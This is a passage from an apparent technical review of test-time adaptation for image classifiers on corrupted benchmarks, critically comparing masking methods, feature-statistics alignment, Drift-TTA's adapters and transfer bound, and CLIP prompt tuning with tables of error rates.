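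The average error of 41.9% for pixel masks is misleading. On brightness, the mean error is 33.9% with a standard deviation of 48.5 points, which is almost exactly what one run at chance (90% error) and two runs near 6% would give. The other four corruptions fit the same pattern. If that is what happened, the other two runs averaged about 18%, not much worse than block masks. Pixel masks would then fail in some runs but not others on CIFAR-10-C, whereas they failed consistently on ImageNet-C.

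A model can specialise to the corruptions it adapts to even when its targets are correct. In a similar test on ImageNet-C by Han and colleagues, a model that trained on the true labels had an error of 38.2% on the ten corruptions it adapted to and 44.7% on the other five. REM with a low learning rate did worse on the ten (45.4%) but better on the five (41.4%). A tenfold higher learning rate reduced REM's error on the ten to 42.1% but increased its error on the five to 44.9%. The best learning rate therefore depends on whether the next corruption will resemble the current one.

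### Why block masks might be more stable

Doloriel and colleagues suggest that a good mask leaves the rest of the image in coherent pieces and doesn't remove the information that the corruption has spared. Masking a single block does both, because most of the picture stays intact and still contains every frequency. Masking scattered pixels breaks up the picture, and masking frequencies may remove the only part of the spectrum that is still useful.

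Rearranging the patches gives the best evidence for coherence. A 6-by-6 block of patches has a boundary 24 patch sides long, whereas 36 separate patches have a total boundary of 144. The table gives ImageNet-C errors for three arrangements, with columns for the shares hidden in the two masked views.

| Arrangement | 10% and 20% | 20% and 40% | 30% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 37.4 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
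| Scattered patches | 51.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 |
| Checkerboard positions | 51.4 | 78.5 | 43.7 |

Block masking has the lowest error at every strength, as the explanation predicts. Hiding more scattered patches creates more edges, which should raise the error, yet increasing the hidden amounts from 10% and 20% to 20% and 40% lowered it by 12 points. The explanation therefore accounts for which arrangement is safest much better than for when the others fail.

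The failures aren't always permanent. With 10% and 20% of the patches scattered, the error exceeded 97% on glass, motion and zoom blur, then dropped to 43.2% on snow without a reset. This may be because a model that gives every view the same fully confident prediction gets no gradient from either part of the loss, so its weights stop changing until images arrive on which its predictions differ.

These results may also resolve a disagreement about where to put the mask. Han and colleagues found that REM was stable on all their datasets only when it hid the object, not the background or random patches. Doloriel and colleagues found almost no difference between masking a random block, a central block and a block over the most varied part of the image. REM's random masks were probably scattered, in which case they may have failed because of their arrangement rather than their location.

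The argument about frequencies is weaker. Blur removes high frequencies and leaves low ones, so a low-frequency mask deletes what blur has spared. With low-frequency masks, errors did rise sharply on blurred images, and no choice of settings prevented it. But Doloriel and colleagues also express their idea as a formula:

$$I = \rho\, C\,(1-\chi)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the image's energy that remains after masking, $C$ is the coherence of the mask (set to 1 for frequency masks), and $\chi$ is the share of the masked frequency band that the corruption has already damaged. A higher $I$ should mean more stable adaptation. On a blurred image, a low-frequency mask has a $\chi$ near zero, so it is fairly safe according to the formula but dangerous according to the verbal argument. Together, the formula and the verbal argument could explain almost any failure. Doloriel and colleagues never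 estimate $I$ and describe it as a way to interpret their results.

The ranking of the masks is better supported than the explanation for it. Block masks remained the most stable when Doloriel and colleagues replaced the entropy term with REM's ranking penalty, skipped unreliable images, or took two or three gradient steps per batch on ImageNet-C.

### Convolutional networks and feeding fish

The advantage of block masks depends on the network. The table gives errors in per cent on a continual stream of ImageNet-C.

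| Network | Unadapted | Block masks | Low-frequency masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 58.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 48.3 | 34.2 | 87.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 43.8 | 30.1 | 85.3 |
| ViT-Base | 55.8 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| ViT-Large | 44.6 | 32.1 | 35.3 |

The gap reverses on traditional convolutional networks, with low-frequency masks about three points better on the first three networks, though Doloriel and colleagues write that it vanishes. Neither mask is impressive there compared with Tent, whose error on ResNet-50 is 62.5%. On ViT-Large, block masks are 3.2 points ahead in the paper's own figures, though Doloriel and colleagues write that low-frequency masks do best.

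Their explanation for the older networks is that convolutions cover overlapping regions, which blurs the edges of a masked block. ConvNeXt fits this explanation. It is a newer convolutional network that first cuts the image into patches, as a transformer does, and low-frequency masks make it collapse. But the older networks also use batch normalisation, which ConvNeXt and the transformers lack, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

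The task may matter too. Doloriel and colleagues tested M2A on corrupted overhead pictures of a fish tank, where the model must judge how intensely the fish are feeding on a four-level scale. The cues are spread over the whole picture, in the density and movement of the fish. On ViT-Large, low-frequency masks lowered the error from 32.2% to 28.5%, slightly more than block masks, which lowered it to 29.5%. On ViT-Base, low-frequency masks raised the error from 37.0% to 39.9%, while block masks lowered it to 34.1%. With only 760 test pictures, a one-point lead on one network is weak evidence that frequency masks suit such tasks. The researchers also reset the model to its source weights at each new severity, so the experiment didn't test long-term stability.

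### When block masks fail too

Without the entropy term, M2A's error rises sharply on some ImageNet-C corruptions even with block masks, while any positive weight that Doloriel and colleagues tried kept it stable. The first version of their paper gives errors for each part of the loss on its own:

| Loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 28.2 | 35.4 |
| Consistency and entropy | 8.3 | 19.8 |
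| Consistency only | 9.3 | 95.8 |
| Entropy only | 89.7 | 98.3 |

Entropy minimisation is a common cause of collapse, but here it prevents it. Doloriel and colleagues argue that it keeps the model from settling on uniform predictions. This is plausible because the consistency term, like CoTTA's loss, gives no gradient once the predictions agree, so it won't reverse a drift towards uncertainty. But SPA remained stable in its own tests without an entropy term, so not every consistency method needs one.

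Although block masks are a stable kind of mask, the other settings still need to be chosen well. In the first version's tests on CIFAR-100-C, taking three gradient steps per batch instead of one raised the error from 19.8% to 97.3%, although the same change helped on CIFAR-10-C. Batches of one or two images could also raise the error on individual corruptions to chance level.

### The conflict with SPA

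SPA relies on low-frequency masks, which Doloriel and colleagues found unstable. Both studies agree that masking high frequencies is disastrous. For low frequencies, the two experiments differ in almost everything except the general idea:

| | M2A with low-frequency masks | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the spectrum open to masking | About 39% | 4% |
| Other altered views | None | Image with added noise |
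| Loss | Consistency and entropy | Consistency |
| Safeguards | Stop-gradient | Stop-gradient, extra layer, confidence rule |
| ImageNet-C stream | No reset between corruptions | One corruption at a time |
| Unadapted error | 55.8% | 44.5% |

The optimiser settings also differ. SPA uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01 for the normalisation layers, while the first version of M2A uses 0.001 for the CIFAR sets. The learning rates alone don't determine how much each model changes per batch, which also depends on the optimiser and the size of the gradients.

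The difference in masks looks important at first. M2A's low-frequency region extends halfway from the centre of the spectrum to its corner, which for a square image covers $\pi/8\approx39\%$ of all frequencies. According to the paper's appendix, the stronger mask deletes 20% of that region, or about 8% of the spectrum, ten times as much as SPA's mask. (The main text instead describes deleting 20% of the whole spectrum, which would be about half the region.)

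But SPA also worked with a much wider mask. *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* tested a mask over all frequencies and reported 67.3% accuracy, only half a point below the low-frequency mask on its own. The mask's width is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

Doloriel and colleagues suggest that SPA's resets hide the gradual collapse, and that its noisy views may help stabilise adaptation. The resets are the better supported explanation, because M2A's low-frequency masks also stayed stable when the model returned to its source weights after each pass. The noisy views can't be necessary for short runs, because SPA's low-frequency mask works without them when the model resets between corruptions, but they might still matter on longer streams.

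Doloriel and colleagues also ran SPA on their continual stream. Its error was 39.8%, between M2A's 37.4% with block masks and 43.4% with low-frequency masks, so SPA can get through one pass without resets. The SPA paper had already reported a test of three rounds on the street scenes from CoTTA's longest test. SPA's score rose from 58.3 in the first round to 59.7 in the second and third, compared with 56.7 for the unadapted model. However, that stream had only 4,800 images, while ten passes of ImageNet-C have 750,000 at the usual 5,000 images per corruption.

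The two sets of findings are compatible because low-frequency masks can help for tens of thousands of images and still ruin a model that is never reset. The headline errors can't be used to tell which method is better, because the tests used different source models and protocols. SPA's own error is 29.9% in its original tests and 39.8% on Doloriel and colleagues' stream. Running SPA for ten passes, and then removing its safeguards one at a time, would show whether they prevent the collapse or only delay it.

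## Drift-TTA: aligning features at every layer

The masking methods compare final predictions, but corruption also changes the features in every earlier layer. Statistics matching corrects those features directly, using averages over many images. Drift-TTA instead compares the features of each corrupted image with those of a cleaner version of it.

### Matching statistics throughout the network

TTT++ matches feature statistics only near the end of the network. Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022), in *ActMAD*, match them at many layers. They store the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of every activation on the training images. For each test batch they compute the same statistics and take one gradient step on

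$$L=\sum_l \left(|\mu_l-\hat\mu_l| + |\sigma_l^2-\hat\sigma_l^2|\right)$$

where the bars add up the absolute differences over all activations in layer $l$. The step changes all the weights. ActMAD keeps separate statistics for each position in the image, since the top of a street scene usually shows sky or trees and the bottom shows road.

On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, ActMAD lowers a WideResNet-40's error from 18.3% to 10.4%. Matching only the last layer gives 12.3%, and merging the positions gives 11.5%. Matching every layer and keeping positions separate matter more for detecting objects in foggy street scenes, where average precision is 47.7 with the full method, 36.0 with the last layer alone and 38.6 with merged positions. ActMAD also works on transformers, lowering ViT-B/16's error on ImageNet-C from 49.0% to 36.9%.

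PEA (progressive embedding alignment) uses similar statistics but leaves the weights alone. Ma, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment*, designed it for small devices that lack the memory for gradients. They store the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the training features after every block of the network. On test images, PEA keeps running estimates $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ and replaces each feature vector $F$ with

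$$F' = (1-w)\,F + w\left[(F-\mu_t)\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}+\mu_s\right]$$

With a single feature, the covariance is the variance. Suppose the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on test images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on training images. A value of 7 is one standard deviation above the test mean, so the bracket turns it into 2, which is one standard deviation above the training mean. With $w=0.5$, the result is 4.5, halfway between 7 and 2. The weight $w$ is 0 for the block whose statistics have shifted least and 1 for the block whose statistics have shifted most.

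The table gives ViT-Base's accuracy in per cent at severity 5 as Ma and colleagues add PEA's parts one at a time.

| Version | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 61.6 | 55.5 |
| Full alignment at every block | 67.0 | 25.2 |
| + a weight for each block | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| + running averages over batches | 75.7 | 64.5 |
| + two altered views | 77.0 | 66.5 |

A batch of 64 pictures can contain at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its statistics depend on which objects it contains as well as on the corruption. This probably explains why full alignment is so harmful on ImageNet-C and why running averages help so much. PEA uses the views only to improve the statistics and the final prediction, which is an average over views, and it has no loss that compares the views.

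On ViT-Base, PEA without views needs 0.9 GB of memory, compared with 6.1 GB for Tent, and takes the same time per batch. It needs statistics from the training data, but a tenth of the training images is enough.

Some of the shift seems common to all classes. *NEO* (Murphy et al., 2026) adapts by re-centring the features, and reports that adapting on one ImageNet-C class improves accuracy on the other 999.

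### What the statistics leave out

The features of clean and corrupted images can have the same statistics even if every corrupted image has the wrong features. Suppose a feature is 1 for a clean picture of a cat and 3 for a clean picture of a dog, and corruption changes the cat's value to 3 and the dog's to 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so a loss that compares only means and variances is zero. Comparing each corrupted picture's feature with that of its clean copy gives a squared error of 4 for each picture.

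Separate statistics for each class would reveal the swap if the class labels were known. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (2022) takes this approach, but it has to rely on predicted classes at test time. In Mirza and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-18, its error was 65.9%, against 66.0% for ActMAD, so using predicted classes made almost no difference there.

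Matching also seems to work better with a loss on the predictions. In *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai (2022) matched the mean and covariance of the last features and added a loss that rewards confident predictions for single images and variety across the batch. On ImageNet-C over all severities, matching alone gave 57.4% accuracy, the prediction loss alone 60.2%, and both together 60.8%. They suggest that matching hardly captures how the features cluster by class. Matching helped more when they mixed all the corruptions and severities in one stream, where adding it to the prediction loss raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

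### Hidden trajectories

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, introduced Drift-TTA to align individual images. They average the features over all the patches of an image after each block $l$, which gives one vector $h_l$ per block. The hidden trajectory is the sequence of these vectors:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) = (h_1, h_2, \dots, h_L)$$

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks with 768 features each, so its trajectory consists of 9,216 numbers. Averaging over patches discards the positional information that ActMAD found useful.

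To measure drift, Sabour and colleagues run the clean and corrupted versions of each image through the unadapted model. At each layer, they divide the average distance between the clean and corrupted feature vectors by the average length of the clean vectors. If the clean vectors have an average length of 10 and corruption moves them by 2 on average, the drift is 0.2.

Conditions with more drift tend to have higher error, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C. Some of this correlation could reflect severity, which raises both drift and error. After Sabour and colleagues remove the average for each severity, the correlation is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.83. On ImageNet-C, the same adjustment lowers the correlation from 0.78 to 0.53, with a wide interval (0.19 to 0.77).

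The link between drift and error therefore looks real, but a correlation can't show that undoing the drift is the best way to lower the error. Tent improves accuracy without restoring the features of clean images.

### The adapters and the loss

Drift-TTA freezes the source model and adds small trainable branches, or adapters, to some of its layers. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the adapted layer computes

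$$y = Wx + b + \alpha\,A\,B\,x$$

The matrix $B$ reduces the input to four numbers, and $A$ turns these into a correction to the layer's output. The adapter multiplies the correction by the gate $\alpha$ before adding it, so a gate of 0.5 turns $(1,-2)$ into $(0.5,-1)$. $A$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the source model.

ViT-B/16 gets three adapters per block, 36 in all. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 589,824 entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 6,144.

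Each training example pairs an image $x$ with a cleaner version $x^{\text{tgt}}$. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_l \left\|h_l^{\theta}(x) - \text{sg}\left[h_l^{0}(x^{\text{tgt}})\right]\right\|^2 + \left\|o^{\theta}(x) - \text{sg}\left[o^{0}(x^{\text{tgt}})\right]\right\|^2$$

where $\theta$ marks the network with adapters, 0 marks the source model and sg is the stop-gradient. The first term aligns the trajectories. The second aligns the class scores $o$, which for CLIP are the similarities between the image and the text for each class. In a network with three blocks of one feature each, a target trajectory of (1, 2, 4) and an actual one of (1, 3, 6) give $0+1+4=5$. Class scores of (2, 0) and (1, 1) add another $1+1=2$, so the loss is 7.

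The targets come from a frozen network, so they would stay fixed even without the stop-gradient. They also differ between images, so a constant output would have a high loss. Collapse is therefore much less of a risk than when both sides of the loss can change.

Two smaller penalties limit the corrections. The first, with a weight of 0.001, is the sum of the squared entries of $AB$ over all adapters. The second, with a weight of 0.05, penalises any difference in an "anchor" image's trajectory or class scores between running the network with and without the adapters. This should keep the adapters from changing how the network processes images that need no correction.

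### Clean targets or corrupted targets

There are two versions of Drift-TTA, which use the same loss on different images:

| Version | Image to correct | Target | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean targets | Corrupted copy | Clean original | Clean original |
| Source-free | Corrupted image after further corruption | Corrupted image | Same corrupted image |

The source-free version of Drift-TTA needs no clean images. It adds more of the same kind of corruption to test images and learns to undo the addition. Sabour and colleagues expect the same correction to undo part of the corruption already in a test image. SPA also learns from further degraded copies, but it uses the same degradations for all corruptions. Adding matching corruption is easy on a benchmark, where software produces the fog, but hard for images taken in real fog.

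The approach works only if corrupting an image further moves its features in roughly the same direction as the original corruption did. Suppose a clean image has features (0, 0), its corrupted version has (1, 0) and the further corrupted version has (2, 0). The adapters learn a correction of $(-1, 0)$, which moves the corrupted image's features exactly back to the clean ones.

If the path bends and the worse version has (1, 1) instead, the adapters learn a correction of $(0,-1)$. Applied to the corrupted image, this gives $(1,-1)$, which is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from the clean features, further away than before. (A real adapter's correction depends on its input, so it needn't be the same for both images.)

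Random corruptions can easily bend the features' path if the more corrupted copy gets fresh noise, because the new noise is unrelated to the old. Sabour and colleagues therefore keep the same random pattern and strengthen it where possible. They measure how far the features move but not in which direction, so their drift measurements don't show whether the path is straight.

The anchor is also a problem in the source-free version, where it is a corrupted image. The penalty then discourages the adapters from changing the kind of image they should correct after deployment. The penalty's low weight may keep the harm small, but the paper doesn't test other weights.

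### What happens at test time

All feature alignment happens before deployment. After that, the adapters' weights stay fixed, and in the simplest version all the gates stay at 1. The model then classifies test images without learning from them.

Only the online version adapts at test time. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It sets all the gates to 1.
2. It takes one or more gradient steps to lower the entropy of the predictions, changing only the gates.
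3. It classifies the batch with the new gates and then resets them.

ViT-B/16 has 36 gates and CLIP has 24. Sabour and colleagues list hidden-trajectory alignment as the online version's adaptation signal, but that version minimises Tent's entropy loss at test time. The trajectories' only role was to determine which corrections the gates can strengthen or weaken. As with MEMO, the reset stops errors from building up but also prevents any learning from earlier images.

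### Results on CIFAR-100-C

For each of the fifteen corruptions, Sabour and colleagues train a separate adapter on the other fourteen and test it on the one they left out. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ViT-B/16 with online Drift-TTA at severity 5.

| Corruption | Unadapted | PEA | Drift-TTA, source-free | Drift-TTA, clean targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.0 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
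| Impulse noise | 54.1 | 71.5 | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Defocus blur | 73.1 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| Fog | 57.1 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Brightness | 86.0 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| Contrast | 44.0 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Pixelation | 47.7 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 71.9 |
| All fifteen | 61.6 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

The source-free version gains 13.3 points over the unadapted model, 0.8 less than PEA. The version with clean targets gains 16.6 points, 2.5 more than PEA. Sabour and colleagues leave out Ma and colleagues' best version of PEA, which uses two altered views and reaches 77.0%. Including it would cut the clean-target version's lead to 1.2 points.

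The source-free version's deficit comes from impulse noise, where accuracy falls by 8.8 points even though the adapter had trained on the other two kinds of noise. On the other fourteen corruptions, the source-free version is about one point ahead of PEA. Sabour and colleagues don't explain the failure. A bent path is one possible explanation, but the clean-target version does well on impulse noise, so the adapters can correct it.

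PEA does best on fog and low contrast. Both change the whole picture fairly uniformly, and means and covariances may describe that kind of shift best. Drift-TTA's largest advantage is on Gaussian noise, where the adapter has already learned from shot and impulse noise.

This prior training makes the comparison with PEA uneven. PEA uses only clean images before deployment, and Ma and colleagues tested it on a continual stream. Each Drift-TTA adapter is trained on fourteen corruptions at all five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, and holding out one corruption at a time only partly follows that advice. A useful baseline would be the same source model after ordinary training on those fourteen corruptions.

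The clean-target results also come from only 2,000 images per corruption, compared with 10,000 for the source-free version. At 78% accuracy, 2,000 images give a standard error of about 0.9 points on each corruption.

With CLIP, both versions beat every other method in the comparison. The source-free version raises accuracy from 35.8% to 47.4%, and the version with clean targets raises it to 48.8%. The best earlier method, BITTA, adapts CLIP's image and text networks together and reaches 42.6%.

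### ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Drift-TTA is well behind the best methods. ViT-B/16's accuracy rises from 55.5% to 60.2% with the source-free version and to 60.7% with clean targets, while PEA reaches 64.5%. FOA reaches 66.1% by using 27 forward passes per batch to search for helpful extra inputs to the transformer.

Drift-TTA still does well on noise. On Gaussian noise, the source-free version reaches 62.0% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for PEA. But on elastic distortion it reaches only 49.4%, compared with PEA's 69.9%, and on fog both versions are slightly worse than the unadapted model. The adapters were trained on 3,000 ImageNet images, about three per class, so more training data might help. With CLIP, the source-free version ties with BITTA at 31.9%.

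### New corruptions with a single adapter

Sabour and colleagues also trained one adapter on all fifteen corruptions and tested it on Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra ones. This is closer to a real deployment, because one model has to handle all the corruptions. The table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy in per cent at severity 5, again for the online version. SF stands for source-free and CT for clean targets.

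| Corruption | CIFAR-100-C: unadapted | PEA | SF | CT | ImageNet-C: unadapted | PEA | SF | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Spatter | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Saturation | 80.7 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
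| Average | 68.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 68.4 |

How well Drift-TTA transfers to corruptions it has never seen, as Sabour and colleagues conclude it does, depends heavily on how similar they are to the training corruptions. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble the noises and blurs in the training set, and on CIFAR-100-C they account for about 95% of the clean-target version's total gain. On spatter and saturation, which do not closely resemble any training corruption, PEA beats both versions on both datasets. The paper's other conclusion, that Drift-TTA beats the baseline throughout, is not quite right, since the source-free version trails PEA on ImageNet-C.

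The experiment also shows that most of Drift-TTA's benefit comes from offline training rather than adaptation at test time. On CIFAR-100-C, the source-free adapter reaches 81.6% with fixed gates, so the online step adds only 1.0 of the 13.7 points gained. It adds nothing to the version with clean targets. On ImageNet-C, the online step adds 0.6 points to the source-free version and 1.0 to the version with clean targets.

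Sabour and colleagues do not test the parts of the loss separately or vary the size of the adapters. An adapter trained only to match the class scores might do just as well, so they have not directly tested the central idea of aligning every layer. ActMAD's comparison of many layers with only the last one suggests that aligning every layer should help, but ActMAD matches statistics and keeps the positions separate. All the Drift-TTA results come from a single run, with an expected variation of about 0.3 points.

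### The transfer bound

Sabour and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the alignment can be on test images than in offline training. Let $r$ be the vector of all differences between the adapted network's outputs and their targets, including those for the anchor. Its average squared length is $R_{\text{off}}$ on the offline examples and $R_{\text{te}}$ on the test examples. Let $\kappa$ be the KL divergence of the test distribution of $r$ from the offline one. Then for any $\eta>0$ for which the average on the right is finite,

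$$R_{\text{te}} \le R_{\text{off}} + \frac{\kappa + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\,e^{\eta(\|r\|^2-R_{\text{off}})}}{\eta}$$

The proof reweights the offline distribution by $e^{\eta\|r\|^2}$, which gives large errors more weight. The inequality follows because the KL divergence between the test distribution and this reweighted one can't be negative.

To get an explicit formula, Sabour and colleagues assume that the offline differences are Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The logarithm is then at most $d\sigma^4\eta^2/(1-2\sigma^2\eta)$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives

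$$R_{\text{te}} \le R_{\text{off}} + 2\sigma^2\left(\sqrt{d\kappa}+\kappa\right)$$

The limit thus rises with the offline error, the number of dimensions and the gap between the offline and test differences. Under the same assumption $R_{\text{off}}=d\sigma^2$, so dividing by it gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{te}}}{R_{\text{off}}} \le 1 + 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{d}}+\frac{\kappa}{d}\right)$$

Suppose a new corruption doubles the variance in every dimension. Then $\kappa/d=\frac12(2-1-\ln 2)\approx0.153$, and the right side is $1+2(0.392+0.153)\approx2.09$. The true ratio is 2, so the bound is quite tight in this case.

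But its practical use is limited. Estimating $\kappa$ requires the cleaner version of each test image, which a deployed system doesn't have. In a real network, the differences are unlikely to have equal variance in every dimension. In the source-free version, the targets are themselves corrupted, so even a perfect match wouldn't mean the features are clean. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies only to fixed adapters and guarantees neither clean features nor better accuracy.

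### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Sabour and colleagues measure this with expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is 80% confident on a group of images and right on 70% of them, the gap for that group is 10 points. The table gives the calibration error at severity 5 (lower is better), with PEA as the earlier method for ViT-B/16 and BITTA for CLIP.

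| Method | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | CLIP, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 10.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Earlier method | 18.0 | 33.4 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| Source-free, fixed gates | 10.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Source-free, online | 9.5 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Clean targets, fixed gates | 8.5 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean targets, online | 8.1 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 12.9 |

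Drift-TTA is much better calibrated than PEA and BITTA, but not always better calibrated than the unadapted model. With ViT-B/16, the source-free online version improves calibration by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100-C, and every version worsens it on ImageNet-C.

The online step improves calibration in three of the four columns, but with CLIP on ImageNet-C it more than doubles the calibration error of both versions. Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident, so the improvements may come partly from correcting underconfidence. On foggy ImageNet-C images, the unadapted ViT-B/16 is right 65.7% of the time and has a calibration error of 48.1. Overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 34.3, so the model must often be underconfident. But on impulse noise in CIFAR-100-C, where the source-free version loses accuracy, the online step raises its calibration error from 12.5 to 24.9.

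## CLIP and multimodal language models

Early test-time adaptation methods for CLIP changed the text that CLIP compares images with and left the image encoder unchanged. Drift-TTA instead corrects the features inside the image encoder, which improves CLIP's accuracy.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector of length one. During training on captioned images, a contrastive loss pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed the others apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector $v$ with a text vector $t_c$ for each class, usually made from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The class probabilities are

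$$p_c=\frac{\exp(v\cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(v\cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of about 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.26 to "cat". Dividing by 0.01 turns the difference of 0.02 into 2, so "dog" gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx88\%$. If a corruption raises the similarity to "cat" by just 0.04, "cat" gets the 88% instead.

### Test-time prompt tuning

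Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, introduced TPT, which adapts the prompt to each image. The text encoder represents the words "a photo of a" as four vectors, and these are all that TPT trains. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It makes 63 random crops, which together with the original give 64 views.
2. It keeps the 10% of views with the lowest-entropy predictions, since a random crop may miss the object altogether.
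3. It takes one gradient step on the four prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average prediction over those views, which is MEMO's loss.
4. It classifies the original image with the new prompt, then restores the old one.

TPT doesn't change the image encoder, so it can move the text vectors towards a corrupted image's vector but can't repair that vector. Shu and colleagues chose to train only the prompt because it gave the largest gain when they compared it with training the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model. Training the image encoder did worst. However, they tested on new photographs, difficult photographs, artworks and sketches, not on corrupted images. On these four test sets, TPT raised the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 CLIP from 57.2% to 60.8%. Combining 80 hand-written prompts gave 59.4% without adaptation.

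The gradient step may contribute very little. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the stages of this procedure separately on ImageNet-A, selecting the confident views raised the accuracy of the views' average prediction by 18.9 points, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03 points. One reason is that step 2 keeps the most confident views, which contribute least to the gradient in step 3. Their measurement isn't a direct test of TPT, which classifies the original image. But averaging the selected views without any training gave 59.6% accuracy on their sample of 2,000 images, while Shu and colleagues report 54.8% for TPT on the full set.

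Confidence is also a poor guide to which views to keep when a better choice could correct a wrong prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that on images where the average prediction was wrong but at least one view was right, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance.

Another weakness is that the prediction on the original image can differ from the average over the views. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) describes cases where this happens, and others where the two make the same overconfident mistake. It proposes a consistency loss that trains the original image's prediction towards a target built from the views.

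### TPT on corrupted images

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) compares TPT with simpler methods at corruption severity 5, using ViT-B/32 for CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/16 for CIFAR-100-C and the larger ViT-L/14 for ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 59.0 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Several prompts combined | 61.4 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
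| View averaging | 65.3 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| TPT | 62.8 | 36.0 | 41.1 |

Combining several prompts beats TPT on two of the three datasets, and view averaging beats TPT on the third. TPT's small gain on CIFAR-100-C comes entirely from low-contrast images, where accuracy rises from 34.5% to 38.0%. On images with Gaussian noise, accuracy falls from 19.7% to 17.3%.

TPT is also slow. It took 23 minutes and 21 seconds to classify 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images, compared with 21 seconds for the unadapted model. This is partly because a new prompt changes the text vector of every class, so TPT must rerun the text encoder on all the class names for each image. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TPT uses 20 GB of memory for a single image.

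Better prompt wording doesn't seem to help much either. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tried prompts that named the corruption, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 23.1% to 22.7%. When they asked CLIP to identify the corruption instead of the object, it was right only 23.5% of the time. TPT did somewhat better on their second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten other corruptions, where it raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.3%.

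### Panda: subtracting what the images share

A crop of a foggy photograph is still foggy. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Panda* that view-based methods therefore do not address the main problem, which is that corruption biases CLIP towards certain classes. They measured this bias by comparing the average probability CLIP gives each class with the class's actual frequency. On CIFAR-10-C, averaging over views increased the bias for 11 of the 15 corruptions.

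Panda makes altered images that keep the corruption and destroy the object. It cuts each image in a batch of 100 into 49 square patches, shuffles the patches of the whole batch, and assembles ten scrambled images from them. It then subtracts the scrambled images' average vector $\bar n$ from every image vector:

$$d_i = v_i - \beta\,\bar n$$

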